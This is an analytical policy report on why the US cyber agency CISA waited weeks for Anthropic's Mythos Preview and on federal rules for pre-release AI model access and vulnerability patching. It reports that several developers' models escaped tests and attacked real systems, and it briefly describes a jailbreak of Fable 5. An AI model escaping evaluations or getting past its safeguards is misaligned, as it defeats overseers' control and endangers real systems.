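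None of this legally prevented CISA from using the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that Anthropic couldn't take Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government while the case continued. Even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, two anonymous people told Axios. Meanwhile, the government was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

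The dispute still complicated adoption by civilian agencies. The government had appealed Lin's order, so an agency that adopted Mythos in April might have had to remove it. The State Department had already replaced Claude with an older OpenAI model in its internal AI system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026).

On 17 April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with other departments, a person familiar with the talks told Axios. By the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the label and adopt Mythos. An anonymous source described the effort to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in".

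Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, thought such exceptions were to be expected when one agency's contract talks set policy for everyone. She said other agencies don't want to be "bound by what was effectively a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

The courts have since reached opposite results under the two laws. In August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Anthropic's good intentions did not affect the result. The ruling lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products in defence work, which is inconvenient for any firm that serves both the Pentagon and CISA. It doesn't bar the products from the government as a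 whole, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### "Arbitrarily blocked"

By June, some agency technology chiefs were angry with ONCD. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* relies on five anonymous sources. One said that many chief information officers "are arbitrarily blocked" while companies use the model, and that anyone in government who wanted to deal further with Anthropic faced a "general prohibition". The same person said ONCD kept technology chiefs from making their own decisions about AI models while putting much of its energy into talks with industry.

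Another complained that "nobody briefed us". Anthropic had held briefings for agency chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). But the complaint was mainly about ONCD, and a company's briefing can't settle whether an agency may use the product, which is what the agency most needs to hear from the White House.

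A third person had spoken to at least three chief information officers. The officers knew they couldn't wait for Mythos, so they were working with industry to patch faster and hear about new flaws sooner.

The fourth person was less critical. They said that some agencies wanted the model more than others, and that it was "not some magical silver bullet", because staff would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. ONCD had also been lobbying for wider access in some cases. This matches what Axios heard in April, that Sean Cairncross, then ONCD's director, was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies.

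Both accounts of ONCD could be right. An office that wanted to arrange access for the whole government might well tell individual agencies not to approach Anthropic. That instruction would look the same as a ban to an agency that heard nothing more for two months. ONCD didn't respond to the complaints, and several of its senior officials, including the head of policy, were preparing to leave.

### Full access, few instructions

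By early June, White House officials had spent some weeks discussing a plan to make CISA the centre for Mythos scans across the government. CISA would use the model to look for flaws in agencies' networks, especially systems exposed to the internet. Three people described the plan in Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, and one, a White House official, said CISA's access was "imminent".

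The idea had merit because one trained team could serve many agencies, which wouldn't each have to negotiate with Anthropic and learn to use the model. But the team would belong to an agency that was short of staff. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, warned on 10 June that using AI for defence would involve "a training curve".

CISA got the model at about that time. On 17 June, a U.S. official and a second person said it had full access to Mythos Preview, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official said the access had begun about a week earlier. "Full" suggests that CISA didn't receive the modified version Barbaccia had mentioned in April, though neither source explained the word.

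The official added that ONCD had not set clear parameters for using the model. Someone still had to decide, for example, which systems CISA could scan, whether it could feed sensitive code to the model, and who would see the results. Without such rules, a team can start work but may hesitate to scan another department's most important systems.

On 6 July three anonymous people told Reuters that CISA was using Mythos to scan government code repositories, where programmers store source code (CNA, *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). One said the work was being done by CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and hacking exercises across the government. Two said the scans had already found many vulnerabilities.

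The reported work examines code, whereas the June plan was about networks. Code is an easier place to start because a team can copy it to an isolated machine and run the model on it without any risk of crashing a live service. But examining code won't reveal a badly configured server, and it misses most commercial software because agencies rarely have the source code.

The chosen team runs hacking exercises, so its members could also do detection testing, but nobody has reported that they used Mythos that way. If the same few people now spend their time checking scan results, CISA may be running fewer exercises than before.

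### Why it took nine weeks

There are four main explanations for the delay, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Explanation | Public record and named or official statements | Anonymous accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's choice | Anthropic selected the first Glasswing members | A company official said it had briefed CISA |
| White House control | Barbaccia said ONCD was coordinating; an OMB spokesperson said it was giving agencies no access | Some people described a prohibition; one said ONCD was lobbying for access |
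| CISA's own disarray | Andersen described limited resources and spending restrictions | None linking these problems to the delay |
| The Pentagon dispute | Trump's order and the court rulings | Officials were drafting a way around the label |

Anthropic's choice explains why CISA lacked the model on launch day, but it only weakly explains why the agency still lacked it in May. By then the company was briefing agency technology chiefs and talking to the White House about giving more users access. There is no public account of Anthropic turning CISA down.

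Axios found it unclear whether turmoil at CISA had played any part in the delay. When Anthropic announced the model, the agency was in a shutdown and had neither a confirmed director nor a chief AI officer. In May, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) demanded a briefing on reports that CISA had left credentials for highly privileged cloud accounts exposed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. No source connects this lapse to the delay, though it might reasonably have made someone hesitate to give the agency a powerful hacking model.

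A problem specific to CISA can't explain why other agencies also had trouble getting Mythos. The Treasury wanted it in April and had to negotiate for it, although the shutdown affected only Homeland Security. Technology chiefs at other agencies were still complaining in June. The Pentagon's label can't be the whole explanation either, because it applied most directly to the Pentagon, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had the model within two weeks of the announcement.

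The White House is therefore the most likely cause of most of the delay, with the Pentagon dispute as one reason its officials wanted to control access. The timing fits, since CISA got access about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, an order on AI security that he had postponed in May. Frazier also cites Politico's report that Bessent feared Cairncross was moving too slowly. The case is still circumstantial, and its most damning details, the "general prohibition" and the arbitrary blocking, come from one anonymous person.

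The NSA and CAISI may also have gone first because they already had a working relationship with Anthropic. An administration official told Axios in April that all the intelligence agencies already used Anthropic, and CAISI exists to test models under agreements with developers. If CISA had no such relationship, somebody had to set one up while the agency was short of money and people.

CISA hasn't said when it asked for the model, and that date is the most useful missing fact. If it asked in early April, it spent most of the nine weeks waiting for others, but if it didn't ask until mid-May, much of the delay was its own. When reporters asked about its access, CISA declined to comment or didn't respond.

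### What CISA has now

Mythos Preview remained Anthropic's newest model only briefly after CISA got it, if at all. Its successor, Mythos 5, was already out when Defense One reported CISA's access, and an export-control order had by then made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. Whether CISA has used Mythos 5 or the current Mythos 5.2 doesn't appear to be public. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into its new access tiers in October, which may have given CISA later models if its access came through Glasswing.

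At least one other civilian department now has some experience with the models. Tony Brannum, the Agriculture Department's chief information security officer, said on 25 August that his department was "starting to pilot some of the Mythos", according to MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality*. Nobody at CISA appears to have made a similar statement on the record.

OpenAI would have been a simpler supplier because it had no dispute with the Pentagon. On 21 April, the day Axios reported that CISA lacked Mythos, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 people who defend federal networks. It began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to the federal government later that month. CISA staff may have attended the demonstration and applied for access, but the published accounts don't mention the agency.

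CISA could presumably buy ordinary GPT-5.6 through the same route as the health department. That would help it review code, but for detection testing it would need GPT-5.6-Cyber, the restricted version. Even less is known about CISA's access to Google's models. CAISI's agreement to test them before release doesn't give CISA's analysts access.

The NSA has been much more open about what it wants. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was talking to developers about "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). That could mean using a company's own service, running a model on government computers, or testing the defences of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

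CISA has also had trouble getting a place in the White House's plans. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and with the critical infrastructure operators that CISA was created to advise. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

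## What US rules promise the government before a model is released

While CISA waited for Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, no rule specified which government agencies should get a powerful new model, or when. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a process for developers to share a model with the government before releasing it. CISA helps design that process, but developers don't have to take part, and the order doesn't guarantee CISA access to any model.

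### The access process in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the access process. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to build it, and had to consult ONCD, the president's science and technology adviser and NIST, among others.

The agencies first had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". CISA therefore has a say in which abilities count. It could ask for tests on a simulated water plant, for example, as well as on a simulated military network. The order doesn't specify who runs the tests, and it gives CISA no money or staff to run any. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but sharing them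 with a water company would be harder if the results, like the process, are classified.

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting CISA's director and several White House officials. The wording is loose, so this could mean setting the general threshold, judging each model, or both. On any reading, CISA's director only advises, so if CISA thought a model was dangerous to hospitals and the NSA disagreed, that model would stay outside the process.

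The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for access. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered only two days would still be within the framework. The order names only "the Federal Government" as the recipient, so the NSA could have the model for the whole period while CISA had no access. The order also does not provide for government access after the partners get the model.

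Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and use. Any developer would want these before sharing an unreleased model, but they could also become grounds for withholding it from a particular agency. A company might well cite them against CISA, which reportedly left privileged credentials exposed on GitHub.

The framework also lets developers and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access. CISA would be an obvious agency to consult about infrastructure companies, but the order doesn't assign it that role.

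CISA's most useful role is in Section 2 of the order, which gave the agency until 2 July to "facilitate access" to security tools for other agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". As a go-between, CISA can recommend a rural hospital to Anthropic, but it can't make Anthropic agree, and the order provides no money for the hospital's bill. The same section led to CISA's June patching directive and to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities.

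Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This conceded little because, as the online law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, the administration would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and the order doesn't invoke one. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so if a developer promised CISA a model under the framework and then changed its mind, CISA could not use the order to hold it to the promise.

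The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Foreign developers are an obvious gap, since a company like Moonshot AI has little reason to give the NSA early access to its next open-weight model. The research service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

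### What thirty days would have allowed

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026. If the framework had existed and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days of early access, the government would have had the model from 8 March. CISA got the model around 10 June, but could have had it about three months earlier if whoever in government received it had shared it with CISA.

A month is enough for a capability evaluation if the test network already exists. UK AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, after five months of building the Zero Energy test network. A month is less suitable for defensive scanning. A team could scan some important code in that time, but programmers keep changing code, and staff need time to confirm what the model finds. For detection testing, a month might barely be enough to get a network owner's permission and agree on the rules. The one-month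 window therefore best suits capability evaluation, which CISA can leave to another agency more easily than the other two.

NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were in some ways broader. They covered access to major new models both before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. They didn't depend on the NSA first finding that a model was good at hacking. But they were voluntary too, and they gave access to NIST's evaluators without promising any to CISA.

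### The memorandum that gave testing to the NSA

On 5 June, Trump issued a companion document on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It required the Pentagon, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to submit standard methods for testing AI systems within 120 days, by 3 October. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director would then review the methods before any publication.

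The benchmark in the executive order measures how dangerous a model might be in an attacker's hands, whereas the memorandum's methods are mainly for checking whether the government's own AI systems are secure, reliable and controllable. The memorandum also calls for a plan for an AI test range for national security work, if money is available. CISA might benefit from both, but the memorandum doesn't name it, and gives the Secretary of Homeland Security only supporting roles, such as helping with a strategy for basic AI security practices.

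The memorandum is much firmer about access than the order. National security agencies must work with industry to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The Pentagon and intelligence agencies had 120 days to speed up their purchasing. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing. The NSA could use such a waiver to keep evaluating a model from a company that the Pentagon no longer wanted as a supplier.

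CISA might qualify for some of this, because the memorandum's definition of the national security enterprise includes agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role". But CISA would have to argue that it fits that definition, so its position is weaker than that of the NSA, which has specific tasks and deadlines. Even the NSA is only told to buy faster and form partnerships with willing companies. The memorandum doesn't oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

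### How the government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power by sending Anthropic an export-control directive. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. This directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department issued the directive, and called it the first known use of its kind.

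The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

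Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its own evidence. If Anthropic's description is accurate, officials were alarmed by a request that defenders would make every day. A rule against such requests would have stopped much of the code scanning the executive order was supposed to encourage.

Anthropic lost both models in a single evening even though it had also cooperated before the launch. The US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

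Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block models, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access to both models returned on 1 July.

The directive didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so it gave CISA no reason to stop using Mythos Preview, which the agency had received about two days earlier. But for nearly three weeks, neither CISA nor any other defender could switch to Mythos 5. The government had shown that it could cut off everyone's access to a model overnight, which is a different power from getting a model to its own cyber agency.

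### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company wrote that it did so at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users.

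Accounts differ on whether the government had to approve each customer or was just told who they were. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which summarises reporting by The Information, says Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case.

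Neither version matches the executive order. The order provides for the government to see a model before the trusted partners do, and it does not mention delaying a public release. In this case, the partners had the model while the public waited. The framework was also unfinished, so OpenAI had no agreed rules to follow. The concerns reportedly came from ONCD and the White House science office, and no public account describes CISA taking part in the decision.

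### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner accepts that no single step created such a system. But he argues that developers can't treat a government request as optional after the administration removed Anthropic's models. A second company then limited its own release on request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given that company the "green light" for a broad launch.

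The argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that by 26 June the order had become an involuntary system of approval, as the paper's author had predicted when Trump signed it.

In response, the administration relies largely on the order's text, which makes the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. It reportedly defended the GPT-5.6 delay as a way to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could use the model. Trump has also ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

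On a close reading, the June directive doesn't contradict the order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The clause on licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce used export controls, which the order doesn't mention. That is a decent legal defence, but it also means the licensing clause protects developers from very little.

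The OpenAI case is weaker evidence of coercion than its timing suggests. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. Still, OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, and it waited for approval as a company would under a licensing system. The main difference is that an ordinary licence comes with published standards and usually a way to appeal.

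The label matters less to CISA than who gets to use the model during the delay. A delay helps the agency only if it receives the model in that time or gets results from someone who has tested it.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

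There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on known tests, and the tasks might give attackers ideas. Those reasons don't apply to the list of agencies that receive a model, how long they keep it, or whether they may use it to scan their own code. CISA helped design the framework and presumably knows these details, but Congress and the utilities that rely on CISA can't tell whether the agency would be better placed for the next model like Mythos than it was for Mythos.

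### The September accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, and to make sure they don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check those controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports.

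CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called these standards "morally binding". The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later.

The accord could still help cyber agencies indirectly, because better controls might stop models from escaping tests and attacking real systems, as several developers' models did that summer. But the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four promises requires a company to show CISA its audits or its models.

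Officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by then. An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore have no agreed minimum standards to check against for a month.

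### The Super Intelligence Force and the November reorganisation

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, named after the term he had told agencies to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. It is also to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

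A month later, CISA was still "conspicuously missing" from the group, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts warned that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The charter provides for coordination with the Department of Homeland Security, so CISA may be contributing through its parent department.

CISA's weakness may be one reason it isn't in the discussions. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios in May that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing, but lacked "the bench strength" to do so. Leaving CISA out makes this weakness harder to fix, because the agency has less chance to argue for the access and staff it needs.

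Sean Cairncross then left ONCD, the White House's cyber office, in November. By 24 November, Clayton was acting director and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was due to be nominated as permanent director, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intended to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies. Early coverage had named Davies as acting director.

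Clayton's two jobs overlap awkwardly. Under the June memorandum, the DNI helps to write the testing methods and the national cyber director helps to review them. If that review was still under way in late November, Clayton had a role in both writing and reviewing the methods. As acting cyber director, Clayton also advises the NSA director on which models count as covered. CISA's director has the same advisory role, but the agency has only an acting director, and Sabin reported opposition from both parties to Michael LoSapio's nomination.

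On 25 November the White House announced that it would move its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, which coordinate policy between departments for the president, MeriTalk reported. The stated aim was to better integrate the government's cyber programmes. The change could help CISA if the Homeland Security Council takes up the agency's requests for models, but it doesn't alter the executive order, which doesn't guarantee CISA access.

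### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who gives what to whom | When | Can anyone enforce it? | Is CISA named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, access framework | Willing developers give covered frontier models to the federal government | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No | Yes, as a designer of the process and an adviser on designation |
| Executive Order 14409, help for defenders | CISA helps agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools, including models where appropriate | CISA's guidance was due by 2 July 2026 | The president can direct CISA, but the order can't compel developers | Yes |
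| National security memorandum | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the DNI give testing methods to White House officials | By 3 October 2026 | The president can direct the agencies, but nobody can sue | No |
| Export-control directive | Anthropic had to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Yes, by the government | No known role |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited the model to partners and told the government who was taking part | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | No formal means known | No known role |
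| White House accord | Companies' internal teams and outside auditors report to board committees | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force charter | The task force gives a report to the president and chief of staff | Within 120 days | Only by the president | Not among the reported members |
| November reorganisation | White House cyber teams move under two presidential councils | Announced 25 November 2026 | Only by the president | Yes, but only for extra hiring |

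## From finding a flaw to fixing it

A model like Mythos Preview gives an agency a list of suspected flaws. Staff then have to confirm that each one is real, remove duplicates, rank the rest by danger, write patches, install them and check that they worked. In the US government these jobs fall to different people, many of them outside CISA. Attackers can use a flaw until someone installs the patch.

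### What the government's scans have found

CISA got Mythos Preview in June 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results from it. The two anonymous people who spoke of a large number of flaws in government code gave no details, and Reuters, in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, could not establish how much code CISA had examined, what kind of bugs it had found, or how serious they were. The flaws could be anything from harmless mistakes to ways into a tax database. CISA also hasn't disclosed which agencies' code it scanned, how many findings held up when a person checked them, or how many of the flaws have been fixed.

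Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that, in the NSA's tests, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing. It found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official cautioned that it could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

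The official's version is safer to rely on. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him, and a frightening example helped his argument for mandatory testing of models before release. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the line literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". The two accounts might describe the same test, if the model found the flaws and the NSA's red team used them to break in. Neither account specifies where the model started, and starting inside a classified network would have removed one of the hardest parts of the test.

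It's also unclear how much of this work required Mythos. In June, during the export-control dispute, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories regularly used other models for security audits. If they are right, CISA could have started some of this work before June with a model anyone can buy.

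### Five hundred reports a week

Finding flaws now takes little effort, but people still have to check them. Suppose a government team receives 500 reports a week and an analyst needs four hours to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. The team has 20 analysts, each with 30 hours a week for this work. That is 600 hours, enough for 150 reports, so the backlog grows by 350 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 3,500, and a report added to the end of the queue waits about 23 weeks. To keep up, the team would need 67 analysts.

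Removing duplicates helps, because people who run similar models on the same code will often find the same bugs. If software could discard 40% of the reports as repeats, 300 would remain. The team can check only 150, so analysts would still have to choose which to check first. At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". But an analyst who ranks reports before checking them has to rely on the finder's estimate of the danger, and the finder may be the same model that produced the false alarms.

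Suppose better tools cut the checking time to one hour per report. The 20 analysts could then check all 500 reports with 100 hours to spare. Something like this may already be happening. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that doubts about validation are "probably a bit outdated", since organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense.

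Patching then becomes the bottleneck. If 200 of the 500 reports are real and new, and developers can write and test 80 patches a week, 120 confirmed flaws go unpatched every week. This backlog is smaller than the backlog of unchecked reports but more dangerous, because each entry comes with a demonstration that it works, so a thief who stole the list wouldn't have to work out which flaws were real.

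CISA can do little about this stage because it doesn't write most of the patches. Vendors patch commercial software, volunteers often patch open-source software, and an agency's own programmers or contractors patch the code it wrote for itself. A model can draft a patch, but somebody who knows the program has to check that the patch doesn't break it. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived seven days after exploits on average, so attackers typically had a week in which even a diligent agency had no patch to install.

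Installing the patch is slow too. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA officials cited these figures in June. They cover organisations in general, so federal agencies may do better or worse.

### The three-day rule

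CISA's main answer is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026. It tells civilian agencies which flaws to fix first and lets them postpone the rest. The directive builds on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA started the list in 2021 with a directive that usually gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, whether it affected a public website or a printer in a locked office.

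The new directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), sets out four questions about each flaw: whether people outside the agency can reach the vulnerable machine, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control of the machine. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw in the standard public catalogue, so each agency only has to work out the first. That requires an accurate inventory of its own machines, and GAO found in 2025 that many agencies had trouble with theirs.

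Four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations. The security software company Tenable groups them by deadline in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for intruders | On the list and gives total control |
| Three days | Some flaws not yet on the list, such as one on an exposed machine that attackers could exploit automatically for total control |
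| 14 days | Most other flaws on the list, and some high-risk ones that aren't |
| 60 days | Lower risks, such as a flaw on an internal machine that attackers could exploit automatically but only for partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, gave reporters a simpler rule. He said a flaw with three or more of the risk factors needs a patch within three days, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tenable's account differs in some cases. Under it, a listed flaw that gives total control of an internal machine, but that attackers can't exploit automatically, needs a patch within three days even though it has only two factors. Butera was probably simplifying, since Tenable was describing the table in the directive.

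The new deadlines might have mattered in the 2024 GeoServer break-in. The flaw the attackers used gave outsiders control of a public server, so it would probably have qualified for the three-day deadline even before CISA listed it. Three days after its disclosure was 3 July, eight days before the attackers first used it.

For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also find out whether an intruder has already got in, because a patch generally doesn't remove one. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable in CISA's guidance. Within two hours of CISA listing the flaw, the agency decides whether it qualifies and, if so, calls in its response team. During the first day, staff save the contents of the machine's memory, which disappear when the power goes off, and only then install the patch. They start isolating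 affected systems after about six hours, look for traces of an intruder on the second day, and finish a report by the end of the third. A large department with a round-the-clock security team could do this, but a small agency might struggle if CISA listed the flaw on a Friday evening.

Butera thinks agencies can manage the three-day deadline. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA can help agencies search for intruders, and Butera pointed out that it had deliberately not chosen a 24-hour deadline.

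Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline, and expects such deadlines to come often, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. He has a point about frequency, because two of the four questions, whether attackers have used the flaw and whether they can automate the attack, depend on what attackers can do. As models get better at writing exploits, the answer to both will more often be yes, and the share of flaws that must be fixed in three days will rise above 1%. Even at 1%, a big agency with 200,000 unpatched flaws across all its machines would have 2,000 to fix in that time, though a single update may fix many of them.

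Lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and noted that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. An agency can sometimes take the affected machine off the internet instead, which moves the flaw into a category with a longer deadline, but it can't easily do that with a website where people apply for benefits.

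The directive also concentrates on machines that outsiders can reach. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), CISA chose this focus because intruders who are already inside mostly use stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which patches don't fix. In the 2024 break-in, too, the attackers moved between machines mostly by guessing passwords.

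### Will agencies comply?

No compliance figures exist for the new deadlines because they only take effect on 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. The best guide is an earlier directive, from December 2024, which required agencies to secure their cloud services by June 2025. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the required settings in place. By February 2026, 78 still had not. If ten agencies caught up every eight months, the last would comply in 2031.

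The count is harsh, since an agency that missed even one setting failed. But some of the missing settings were basic, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary" to make agencies comply fully and on time. Federal law requires agencies to obey the directives, but CISA has no way to punish them when they don't. The 2021 directive behind the list of exploited flaws had the same weakness. SecurityWeek noted that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing deadlines.

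CISA's main way to put pressure on agencies under the new directive is a yearly report on their progress, which goes to the homeland security secretary, the national cyber director and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The OMB director could matter most, because OMB draws up the president's budget request for every agency.

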